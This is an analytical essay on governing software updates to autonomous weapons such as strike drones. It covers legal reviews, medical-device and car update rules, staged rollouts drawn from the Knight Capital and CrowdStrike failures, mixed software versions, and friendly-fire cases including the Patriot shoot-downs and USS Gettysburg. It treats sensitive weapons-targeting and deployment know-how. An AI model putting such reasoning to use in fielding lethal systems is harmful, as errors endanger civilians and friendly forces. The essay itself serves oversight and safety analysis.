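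Article 36 covers "new" weapons and doesn't mention modifications. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets the duty as covering an existing weapon after a change to its function, and a weapon that has passed a legal review and then been modified. Read literally, the guide would require lawyers to look at the radio update too, though they could dismiss it in a few minutes. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews of modifications, while the 2012 version mentioned only legal reviews of weapon systems in general. Neither the guide nor the directive sets an error-rate threshold.

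The launcher update deserves the most legal attention because a truck-mounted rocket launcher seen from above can look a lot like a truck carrying pipes. The lawyers would need to know how often the new model confuses the two, and whether the commander can restrict the drone to areas without civilian traffic.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field is a harder case because it can change after its legal review without anyone deciding to modify it. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban would probably cover a weapon that rewrote its own targeting rules in flight, but might not cover a drone that learned only how to save battery power. A simple way to avoid this problem is to freeze the model before each mission and treat anything learned afterward as a proposed update for engineers and lawyers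 to examine.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, one of which closely follows Article 36 and likewise refers to new weapons. Many states favor banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, while the United States and Russia have resisted a new binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a stricter rule. The states' expert group had to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. It is unconfirmed whether that conference agreed on anything about modified or learning weapons.

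### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have a similar problem with retrained models. In the United States, a company normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement discourages companies from retraining software that looks for tumors in scans, even when newer scans would improve the model.

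In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes before a company makes them. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the specific changes the company expects to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and what results a new version must achieve. If a later version follows the plan and meets its limits, the company can release it without a new application.

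A plan for the imaginary drone could allow retraining on new pictures of tanks under these limits:

- The new model gets wrong no more than 1% of the stored pictures that the approved model classified correctly.
- It labels none of 300 new pictures of tractors and buses as tanks. If the pictures resemble what the drone will see, this shows with 95% confidence that it makes such mistakes less than 1% of the time.
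- The camera, the lock-on threshold and the list of targets stay the same.

The retraining update could then go out within days if it met the limits. The launcher update would need a new review. An FDA plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so a tumor detector would likewise need a new review if its maker wanted it to diagnose strokes as well.

The limits also define in advance which errors are acceptable, whereas a test such as "substantially differs" postpones that argument until the developer has a finished model to defend. The 2023 directive appears to allow such a plan, because the senior officials could include it in the scope of their approval.

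A weapon plan would go out of date faster than a medical one, though, because an enemy who learns what the drone recognizes will disguise his tanks. The 300 pictures should therefore come from recent flights, and the plan should expire after a few months. Checking the answers is also harder, because a drone unit may never learn what its drone hit, whereas a hospital can often compare the software's answer with a later biopsy.

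### Approving the manufacturer's process: cars

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates to cars in countries that apply it, which include Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. Officials first audit the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issue a certificate that lasts up to three years. As in continuous authorization, officials approve the process behind the releases.

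For each update, a car manufacturer must assess and record whether the change affects anything that officials approved when they certified that type of car, such as braking or emissions. The manufacturer must also check whether the update adds or changes functions. An update that only changes a map color needs no further approval. If an update affects the approved braking performance, the manufacturer must ask officials to extend the approval or issue a new one.

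The regulation is particularly strong on record-keeping. Manufacturers can give the software behind each approval an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. They must know which cars an update is meant for and confirm that it is compatible with each car's configuration. An equivalent rule for drones would have tied the 50% success rate that the Nemesis brigade reported for TFL-1 to a software version. It would also let an investigator check whether a drone that hit a bus was running an approved model.

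The regulation's weakness is that the manufacturer is the first to judge its own update. An auditor may not find a mistaken judgment until the update has reached thousands of cars. The regulation suits changes whose effects engineers can trace, such as the radio update. For retraining, it needs something like the numerical limits in an FDA plan, because even an honest manufacturer with excellent records can overlook the tractors.

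### The three updates compared

The table shows whether each rule would require a new review of the imaginary drone. The counter-drone, medical and car rules don't cover strike drones, so those rows apply their tests by analogy.

| Rule | Radio update | Retraining update | Launcher update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | No | Only if outside the earlier approval | Yes, unless already approved |
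| Counter-drone memorandum, safety review | Only if it creates a new risk | Unclear until someone tests it | Very likely |
| Legal review, as the ICRC reads Article 36 | Yes, but brief | Yes, using new test results | Yes, in depth |
| FDA-style change control plan | Probably not | No, if it meets the plan's limits | Yes |
| UN Regulation 156 | Only if it affects an approved function | Only if it affects approved performance | Yes |

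The rules largely agree on the launcher update and differ most on retraining, which may be the second most common change a drone force makes, after changes to radio settings. Of the five rules, only the change control plan sets numerical targets in advance that a retrained model must meet.

A series of small changes can also defeat a rule that compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose each retraining turns 1% of the previous model's correct answers into errors, while other improvements keep the average steady. Every update stays within a 1% limit. After a year of updates every two weeks, if later versions don't repair the earlier losses, the share of the approved model's correct answers that have become errors is

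$$1-0.99^{26} \approx 23\%$$

The 2023 directive, as written, avoids this problem because it compares a modified weapon with the one officials approved. A drone force could do the same by keeping the approved model and running both it and each new model on the stored pictures, which would add only minutes to each update.

The radio update shows a different gap, because it can affect systems other than the drone. A friendly air-defense battery may recognize the drone partly by its radio signal. If the battery's threat file lists only the old band, its software may treat the drone as an unknown aircraft. Most of these rules treat the update as minor, which it probably is for the drone itself. The drone's reviewers are focused on the drone, and nobody has a reason to review the battery because it hasn't changed. Regulation 156 comes closest to covering this, because it requires manufacturers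 to identify how an updated system depends on other systems in the same car. A military version could require the developer to list every other system that relies on what the update changes, and to tell the operators of those systems before the release.

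## Staged rollout and rollback, from Knight Capital and CrowdStrike to fielded weapons

Reviewers can follow every rule on material changes and still approve an update with an unnoticed fault. Google has had so many outages after releases that its engineers now assume any new release may contain a bug, as Hilton (2017) explains in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*. They limit the damage with a staged rollout, releasing an update to successively larger groups and checking the results before each step. If the small first group, called the canary group, has problems, the engineers can order a rollback to the earlier version.

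A drone force could also release its updates in stages. But staged rollout works best when machines survive their failures and report them, and strike drones often do neither.

### How civilian operators stage a release

In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version of a web service fails 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it only 5% of the traffic, instead of all of it, reduces failures from 20% of all requests to 1%. Engineers could easily overlook a 1% error rate, so they have to count errors separately for the machines running the new version (the canary group) and those still running the old one (the control group).

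The group on the new version and the group on the old one should run at the same time. If an engineer compares Monday's results under the new version with Sunday's under the old one, the difference may only reflect how people's behavior changes between weekends and weekdays.

The engineers also need a stopping rule that specifies in advance what result will halt the rollout. Google advises choosing a few measurements, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect problems users would notice. The smallest group can reveal crashes and failed requests, but subtler faults may take a larger group and more time to detect. A rule that is too strict produces false alarms, and the operators may start ignoring it.

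A team that releases every day can't observe each canary group for a week unless it runs several groups at once. Google strongly advises against that because the updates can affect each other's results. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary groups can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That is a large benefit for little effort, but most incidents still require other safeguards.

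### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage firm that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release made it trade more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

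Knight's software split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, if anything started Power Peg, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

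In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to open on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace an old feature called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and on that server the flag still started Power Peg.

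Knight had copied the new code to its servers in stages, but this gave it little chance to find the fault because the exchange's program hadn't opened yet. The updated servers presumably had no live orders of the new kind, and Knight had no results to check between stages. At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when orders for pre-market trading reached the system, it began sending staff emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

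Once the market opened, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth sent order after order. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They rolled back the seven good servers by removing the new code, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg too.

Knight Capital's rollback failed because it restored the old code without restoring the old meaning of the flag. A drone force could make the same mistake. Suppose command 7 tells a drone to test its motors, until an update to both the drone and the pilot's tablet changes it to mean "abort". If technicians then roll back the drone but not the tablet, a pilot who presses "abort" will start a motor test. Developers should therefore test the rollback before release, using the same combination of drone and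 tablet software versions that crews would have afterward.

According to the SEC, a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the loss grew evenly, at about $10 million a minute, a rule to disconnect within five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. Knight later paid another $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

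### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of its main program, the sensor, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike didn't stage the data files that help the sensor recognize new kinds of attack, much as a mission data file helps an aircraft recognize new radars.

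At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty data file. According to TechTarget, Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The outage halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added a template in February for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no error for months because every test and every released file had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field. One entry in the July file required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

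CrowdStrike's validator, the program that checks data files before release, relied on the same definition. That definition called for 21 fields, so the validator passed the file, which used 21. Nobody had tested the new entries in the sensor itself.

CrowdStrike also trusted the new file because four earlier entries for the same template had worked. But none had tested the 21st field, just as most of the 400 successful drone flights in the earlier example hadn't tested the new behavior in smoke. Microsoft's certification tests couldn't have found the problem either, because they covered each sensor release only with the data files that existed at the time.

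A canary group would almost certainly have caught this fault, because an affected sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of the kind of activity the template covered. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 computers and waited an hour, it would probably have seen hundreds of them go offline and stopped the rollout.

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. It didn't restore computers already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting, according to heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster*. Organizations had to repair these by hand, one at a time, unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

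CrowdStrike changed both the software and the way it releases data files. The sensor now checks that an input exists before reading it, and automated tests put specific values in every field. The company tests each new entry before release, sends it to a canary group and then to larger groups, and waits between steps to collect results. By July 2025, the sensor could also detect a crash loop and switch the computer to a safe mode, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). Customers could lock their computers to one version of the data, which would also be useful to a brigade about to start an offensive.

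CrowdStrike releases data files quickly because attackers change their methods, but these changes make customers in the last group wait longer for protection. The same delay would do more harm to a drone brigade whose current software no longer gets through the enemy's jamming.

### Staged updates to fielded weapons

DevDroid, a Ukrainian company whose ground robots can carry machine guns and grenade launchers, provides the closest documented case of a staged weapon update. The company says it can design an improvement, try it with one brigade and install it on all its active robots within a week, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania actualiza sus robots militares igual que un móvil*. It normally sends updates every few weeks but can send an urgent fix within minutes. RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026) also describes regular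 remote updates, citing Business Insider.

The first brigade is effectively a canary group. But this is the company's own account, and it is not known how many robots take part, how many missions they complete or what result would stop the release. A fix that reaches the front within minutes presumably skips this trial.

The German drone maker STARK and IBM's German branch have developed a system for installing new software on drones in the combat zone, including loitering munitions, which can wait in the air for a target (UNN, *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield*). STARK claims in its marketing that it can retrain and redeploy AI "in hours" using battlefield data (*Agentic C2 Software for Multi-Domain Operations*). It is unclear whether a few drones receive the new model first. If the whole process takes only hours, those drones could complete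 only a handful of flights before the rest are updated.

### How many sorties a canary group needs

Suppose an update contains a fault that appears in a fraction $p$ of sorties, or individual missions. If the sorties are independent, the chance that a canary group sees it at least once in $n$ sorties is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Fault appears in | 10 sorties | 50 sorties | 100 sorties | 300 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
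| 10% of sorties | 65% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% of sorties | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% of sorties | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

A canary group that flies 50 sorties will therefore probably miss a fault that appears in 1% of sorties. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the group needs about 300 sorties, the same number that this formula gave for the abort trials. If DevDroid's first brigade ran ten robots twice a day for three days, it would have about a 45% chance of seeing such a fault.

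Ukraine flies enough sorties overall, but a single drone model may not. Army Technology (2026) reports that Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, or about 2,250 a day. A model responsible for 1% of them would make about 22 strikes a day, from about 45 sorties if half succeed. A canary group with a tenth of those drones would need more than two months to fly 300 sorties. In a two-week update cycle it would fly about 63, with a 47% chance of encountering the fault.

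These figures also assume that somebody recognizes the fault. If a drone turns away from a tank and hits a bus while another drone is filming, one case is enough to reveal it. But many faults only make a drone miss, and drones already miss often. Suppose the old version succeeds in half its sorties and the new one in 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the force needs about 300 sorties with each version. If the new version succeeds in 49%, the force needs about 31,000 with each.

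A simple stopping rule can also halt a harmless update. If a drone normally misses half the time, a commander who halts the rollout after three misses in a row has a 98% chance of doing so within 50 sorties, even if the update changed nothing. It would be better to compare the new version's miss rate with the old version's in the same week, and to stop immediately if a drone attacks a wrong target.

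Still, even a very small canary group is worth having. If an update makes every drone miss, five sorties will usually be enough to raise suspicion, because a drone that normally hits half the time would miss five times in a row only about 3% of the time. If the Russian programmers who disabled the stop command had given their release to one crew first, that crew would probably have discovered the problem before anyone else could be hurt. Rare faults will often appear only after most of the force has the update, so monitoring has to continue after the rollout is complete.

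### Missing records and changing enemies

When a CrowdStrike sensor crashed, the company could see that it had stopped reporting, and somebody could still examine the computer. A one-way drone usually destroys itself whether it hits or misses. If a fault appears in 1% of sorties and the force never learns of half those cases, a canary group's chance of detecting it in 50 sorties falls from 39% to 22%, and the group needs about 600 sorties for a 95% chance.

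The missing records may also be the most important ones. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські НРК навчили передавати голосові повідомлення та давати двосторонній звʼязок (відео)* describes a function DevDroid added in August 2026 that lets a robot drive a preset route through an area without a signal, such as a forest or tunnel, and return control to the operator on the other side. The robot can report what happened inside once it comes out. If it doesn't come out, the operator can't tell whether it hit a mine, got stuck or left the road because of a fault in the new software. Because the function operates only where there is no reliable link, developers will get the least live telemetry on the part they changed.

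Better links help with the rest of the mission. Starlink terminals have kept Ukrainian operators connected to ground robots for much longer than ordinary radio did, according to BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*. Crews can also supply some of the missing information. In Ukraine's Mission Control service, they enter the launch type, route, task and drone details for each mission, NextGen Defense reports. If they also entered the software version, analysts could compare losses between versions even when no drone sent back data.

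Jamming can block updates as well as telemetry. Drones within reach of a network would get the new version first, and they may face the weakest jamming. Even without that problem, a canary brigade in a quiet sector may get excellent results that are a poor guide to performance in a sector where the enemy has newer jammers. A fairer trial would give every brigade some drones of each version and choose at random which version flies next. Crews would then have to know both versions' faults, and drones with different software would share the same airspace, which creates a risk of fratricide.

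The enemy also learns from the canary group. A Russian crew that recovers one of the first updated drones, or just records its radio signals, can start working on a response before most of Ukraine's drones have the update. The longer each rollout step lasts, the less time the new version may have in wide use before the enemy can defeat it.

Some faults appear only when many drones have the update. Suppose the new software makes a jammed drone switch to the quietest radio channel. This will probably work for two updated drones. When all 40 drones in the sector have the update, they may switch to the same channel and block each other's signals. Two drones would not reveal this fault however many sorties they flew, so the force needs to fly large groups together on a range or simulate them before the later steps.

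A canary drone can also interfere with drones that still run the old version. If its stronger transmitter disrupts them, both groups will do worse, and comparing them may show nothing wrong. Google recommends also checking results against fixed targets, because a canary group and a control group can get worse together. One such target could be a minimum success rate for all the drones in the sector.

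When civilian software is updated through a canary release, which goes to a small group of users first, a fault usually does little harm. A user whose web page fails to load can try again. But if the first updated drone attacks an ambulance, stopping the rollout protects only the people near drones that haven't been updated yet. The early stages should therefore take place on a test range, then in areas without civilians, even though testing there provides weaker evidence of how the drone will behave on a busy road.

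### When the old version no longer works

A rollback can't reach drones that have already launched, and one under terminal guidance often has no link over which anyone could stop it. Drones in a dugout with their batteries disconnected can't receive a rollback either, so crews need a message telling them not to fly the faulty version until someone replaces it.

Rolling back may also restore a version that the enemy has learned to defeat, since that is often why a drone force updates its software. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, could go back to the previous day's data and lose only some protection against new attacks.

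In a hypothetical case, new jamming cuts a drone's success rate from 50% to 10%. A software update restores it to 50%, but crews then find that the new version locks on to the wrong vehicle in 2% of sorties. Over 100 sorties, the old version would hit about ten targets, while the new one would hit about 50 and attack two wrong vehicles. A full rollback would prevent those two attacks but lose about 40 hits, and soldiers who depended on the drones might die as a result.

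The commander can use different versions on different parts of the front. Crews could keep flying the new version over empty fields and trenches, and use the old one, or no drones at all, near roads with civilian traffic. To do this, crews need to know which version each drone carries and have the old one available.

Developers could make rollback easier by storing the old and new software versions on every drone and letting the pilot choose one before launch. But Knight Capital left old code on its servers, where a reused flag could start it. A drone with two stored versions should show the pilot which one is running, and should not arm if the tablet is set up for the other.

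## Mixed software versions in one force and the risk of firing on friends

A commander who runs old drone software in some sectors and new software in others creates version skew, in which systems that must work together run different software. With weapons, the danger is that a drone running one version will misidentify a drone running the other as an enemy.

Every staged rollout causes version skew for a while. If a fraction $p$ of the drones has the update and drones meet at random, the share of meetings between different versions is

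$$2p(1-p)$$

When 10% of the drones have the update, 18% of meetings between two drones involve different software versions. That share peaks at 50% when half the force has the update. A slower rollout keeps the force mixed for longer.

Forces also end up with mixed versions without planning to. A unit that has been out of contact for two weeks may miss an update, and a munition in a sealed crate keeps the software it left the factory with. Manufacturers release updates on their own schedules, and allies may install them months later or not at all.

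Large weapons have the same problem. The US Navy's Aegis system controls the radars and missiles on its cruisers and destroyers. It is due to receive a single software build in six successive deliveries, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*. A newer build, Baseline 10, is also entering service. In 2025 testers were working with Baseline 9.2.1 on the cruiser Chosin and Baseline 9.2.3 on the destroyer Frank E. Petersen Jr., while the destroyer Jack H. Lucas had Baseline 10.0.

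### Twenty-one pairings and 84 cases

Six versions of a drone's software can meet in $6 \times 7 / 2 = 21$ pairings, 6 of a version with itself and 15 of different versions. If the enemy uses four jammer configurations, testers have 84 cases to cover, 60 of them with mixed versions. Even 20 trials of each case, which left an upper limit of 14% in the abort example, would take 1,680 trials.

The testing must also continue for as long as the force releases new versions. If the force retires its oldest version with each release, every release creates six new pairings and so 24 new cases. At 20 trials per case and one release every two weeks, the force would need to run about 34 trials a day.

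This still leaves out many combinations. Three drones flying together can run 56 combinations of the six versions, and an air-defense battery with three versions of its own adds 18 pairings between drone and battery. Simulators can cover many of these cases, but they must first be checked against real equipment.

That can be difficult even for a single pair. In March 2025, Chosin practiced tracking targets with the destroyer Mustin over a network that lets ships share radar data. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network, and mechanical and electrical trouble aboard Chosin cut the test period short. DOT&E didn't attribute the problems to differences between software versions.

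### How two versions misread each other

The best-documented example of mismatched versions among weapons comes from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. An IFF interrogator sends an aircraft a coded radio question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The American services and some allies were developing equipment for a new encrypted form of IFF, Mode 5, in separate programs. In June 2013 they tested much of it together for two weeks off the US East Coast, as DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* describes.

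Many of the interrogators and transponders worked together. But some command systems couldn't pass a Mode 5 identification directly over Link 16, the military data link that ships and aircraft use to share what they see, because only some systems had the latest version of the message standard. The others were due to get it later. One crew could therefore know that an aircraft was friendly but be unable to tell another crew over the normal link. Analysts had to reconstruct the missing data after the exercise, which was slow and complicated.

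Two software versions can also exchange messages perfectly and still apply different identification rules. Suppose an air-defense battery classifies an aircraft as hostile only if it gives no IFF reply, flies fast and heads straight for the battery. The enemy starts flying zigzags, so the developer drops the condition about heading. A fast friendly drone with a broken transponder can now fly safely past a battery with the old software, but the next battery, which has the new software, may shoot it down even though it is flying the same way.

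Mixed versions are also dangerous when systems must agree on which one acts. Suppose two drones have found the same tank. Under the old software the nearer drone attacks, while under the new software the drone with more battery power does. Either rule works well when both drones use it. But if one drone has each version, and the new-version drone is nearer while the old-version drone has more power, each waits for the other. If the old-version drone is nearer and the new-version drone has more power, both attack and may collide.

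Lists of friendly signatures can also go out of date. If a brigade paints a new recognition mark on its truck roofs in June, a drone packed in April will recognize only the old one, even if it passed every test before it was packed.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both cases and a third in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Its full report is classified, but the public summary describes several shortfalls.

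The board wrote that Mode 4 IFF, the encrypted form then in use, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were too weak to give crews a shared picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

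The board estimated that, with so many flights and about 60 batteries, there were millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a one-in-a-million chance of firing by mistake would lead to about two shoot-downs in two million observations. Testers could never have demonstrated a rate that low on a range, because it would take about three million trials without a mistaken firing.

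The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes one of the cases in much more detail. The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time, when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the jet.

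The inquiry found faults on both sides of the IFF exchange. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and certain power failures might not show in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the IFF successfully before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

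The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought this might have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. It also criticized the computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles because they covered models from all over the world instead of reflecting the known threat from Iraq.

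*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the failure as one of eight contributory factors.

Neither public summary attributes the shoot-downs to a recent software upgrade or a mismatch between versions. The Defense Science Board mentions that batteries used both new and older interceptor missiles, but doesn't connect this with the shoot-downs. So the Patriot cases don't prove that mismatched versions caused any deaths.

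The Tornado case shows a configuration mismatch, because the battery lacked codes that the rest of the coalition was using. A battery that can't get this week's codes probably can't get this week's software either. Loading the codes might not have saved the crew, though, since a power failure could have disabled both Mode 1 and Mode 4.

The third incident was closer to the imagined loop in which a diving drone and a battery react to each other. On 25 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted the jet, according to FlightGlobal. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy's. A test of the Patriot alone would not have shown how a friendly pilot would respond to its radar.

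### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group attacking the carrier's strike group. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other missed the second jet, passing one or two plane-lengths behind it.

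The Navy released its investigation a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the findings on the equipment. Gettysburg's Link 16 was "noticeably degraded" in the weeks and hours before the shooting, and the ship lost the link many times. Its IFF also failed intermittently. For example, it sometimes showed stale returns, and sometimes didn't show Mode 5 replies or match them with tracks from the radar-sharing network. The people on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working.

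According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16 was down that evening from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm. When the ship fired at about 11:25 pm, the link had been back for more than two hours, but the two jets still appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly, along with distractions on watch.

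They also found serious human failures. They judged that the captain was wrong to fire given the information he had, and an officer who could have ordered a ceasefire didn't do so for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Navy's own short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, backup and cohesion as causes but doesn't mention the equipment. In Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), a retired captain at RAND blames faults in the IFF and in the system for locating friendly units, as well as the crew's poor training.

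Neither the Navy's short account nor the findings quoted in the press link the Gettysburg shooting to the ship's modernization or to a version mismatch. An upgrade problem is still a natural suspicion, since American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) reports that Gettysburg was the first ship to emerge from a years-long modernization program.

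A Navy officer told reporters that the ship's IFF had a software problem with interoperability, and that it affected ships "across the board". This is some evidence against version skew as the cause, because a fault on every ship doesn't depend on differences between their versions. But the repair could create skew. More than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting, and unless they all get the corrected software at once, some will identify aircraft more reliably than others. A captain who relies on another ship's identifications needs to know whether that ship has the fix.

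The clearest lesson of the Gettysburg case is that two ships with matching software versions can still fail to share identities because a link is degraded. A check between their systems in port would therefore have been little help at 11:25 that night.

Friendly fire between allies can be even harder to trace. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti F/A-18 reportedly shot down three American F-15Es. Days later, NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* reported that it was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF on. This is not enough information to tell whether software played any part.

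### Agents that cooperate only with their own kind

Software that learns its behavior by training, unlike the software in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, can differ between versions in ways nobody wrote down. Researchers usually train cooperating agents by self-play, in which copies of an agent practice together until they do well. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explained that self-play can produce very specialized conventions that fail with new partners. They studied Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving each other hints.

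The problem appears in much simpler tasks. Suppose two drones that can't communicate must choose the same one of ten landing sites. Nine are equally good, and the tenth is slightly farther away. Two copies trained together might learn to always meet at site three, while copies from another training run might learn to meet at site seven. If each run picks one of the nine good sites at random, drones from separate runs will meet only about 11% of the time.

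Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced, uses known symmetries in a task to prevent such arbitrary choices. In the landing example, it would in effect shuffle the labels of the nine equal sites during training, so the drones could not use a label like "site three" to coordinate. The tenth site stands out however the sites are labeled, so both drones would learn to go there. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with separately trained partners and, in preliminary results, with people.

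Retraining by the same developer is enough to cause the problem. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes "arbitrary handshakes" that fail between agents trained independently with the same algorithm. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right. The side they learn is random in each training run, so robots from separate runs would crash half the time. If a force retrained its drones' collision avoidance every two weeks, drones running different versions could collide in the same way, even if drones running the same version never did.

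Mixing drones from different manufacturers adds another difficulty. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) reports that agents trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners did well when those partners came from the same training framework but poorly when they came from other frameworks. Two companies could each show good results with unfamiliar partners and still supply drones that fail to coordinate with each other.

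Better training methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *OvercookedV2* (2025) tested agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen. Agents trained by self-play invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, some stalled and others kept delivering the wrong dish. Other-play improved results in most kitchen layouts, but scores stayed far below those of agents playing with their usual partners. None of the methods tested solved the task.

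These experiments used games, where a failure to coordinate harms no one. Many drones also follow coordination rules that were written by programmers rather than learned, and other programmers can read and copy those rules. It is unclear how much of the group-control software used in Ukraine is learned. But the experiments suggest a simple regression test for any group software: run each new version together with every older version still in service.

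Suppose pairs of version 4.2 complete 96% of simulated missions, pairs of 4.3 complete 97%, and mixed pairs complete 60%. A team that tests each version only with itself sees a small improvement. Halfway through the rollout, when half of all pairs are mixed, the overall rate falls to about 78%.

### Checking versions before weapons cooperate

One remedy is for two drones to exchange signed messages before they cooperate. Each message identifies the sender's software version, its model weights and the date of its friendly-signature list. Each drone then looks up the combination in a table of tested pairings. If the combination isn't there, the drones keep apart and don't pass each other targets.

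This would prevent the two drones from attacking the same tank under different rules. But it needs a working link, which the enemy will jam, and the messages may reveal the drones' positions. Silence could also come from either an enemy or a friend with a broken radio. If a weapon attacked whatever failed the check, a fault like the Tornado's would be just as deadly. A failed check should therefore stop cooperation without counting as evidence that the other system is hostile.

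The check also has to happen during the mission. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. A similar exchange every few minutes might have shown Gettysburg's crew that their picture was unreliable, if someone on watch had seen the warning.

### Retiring old versions

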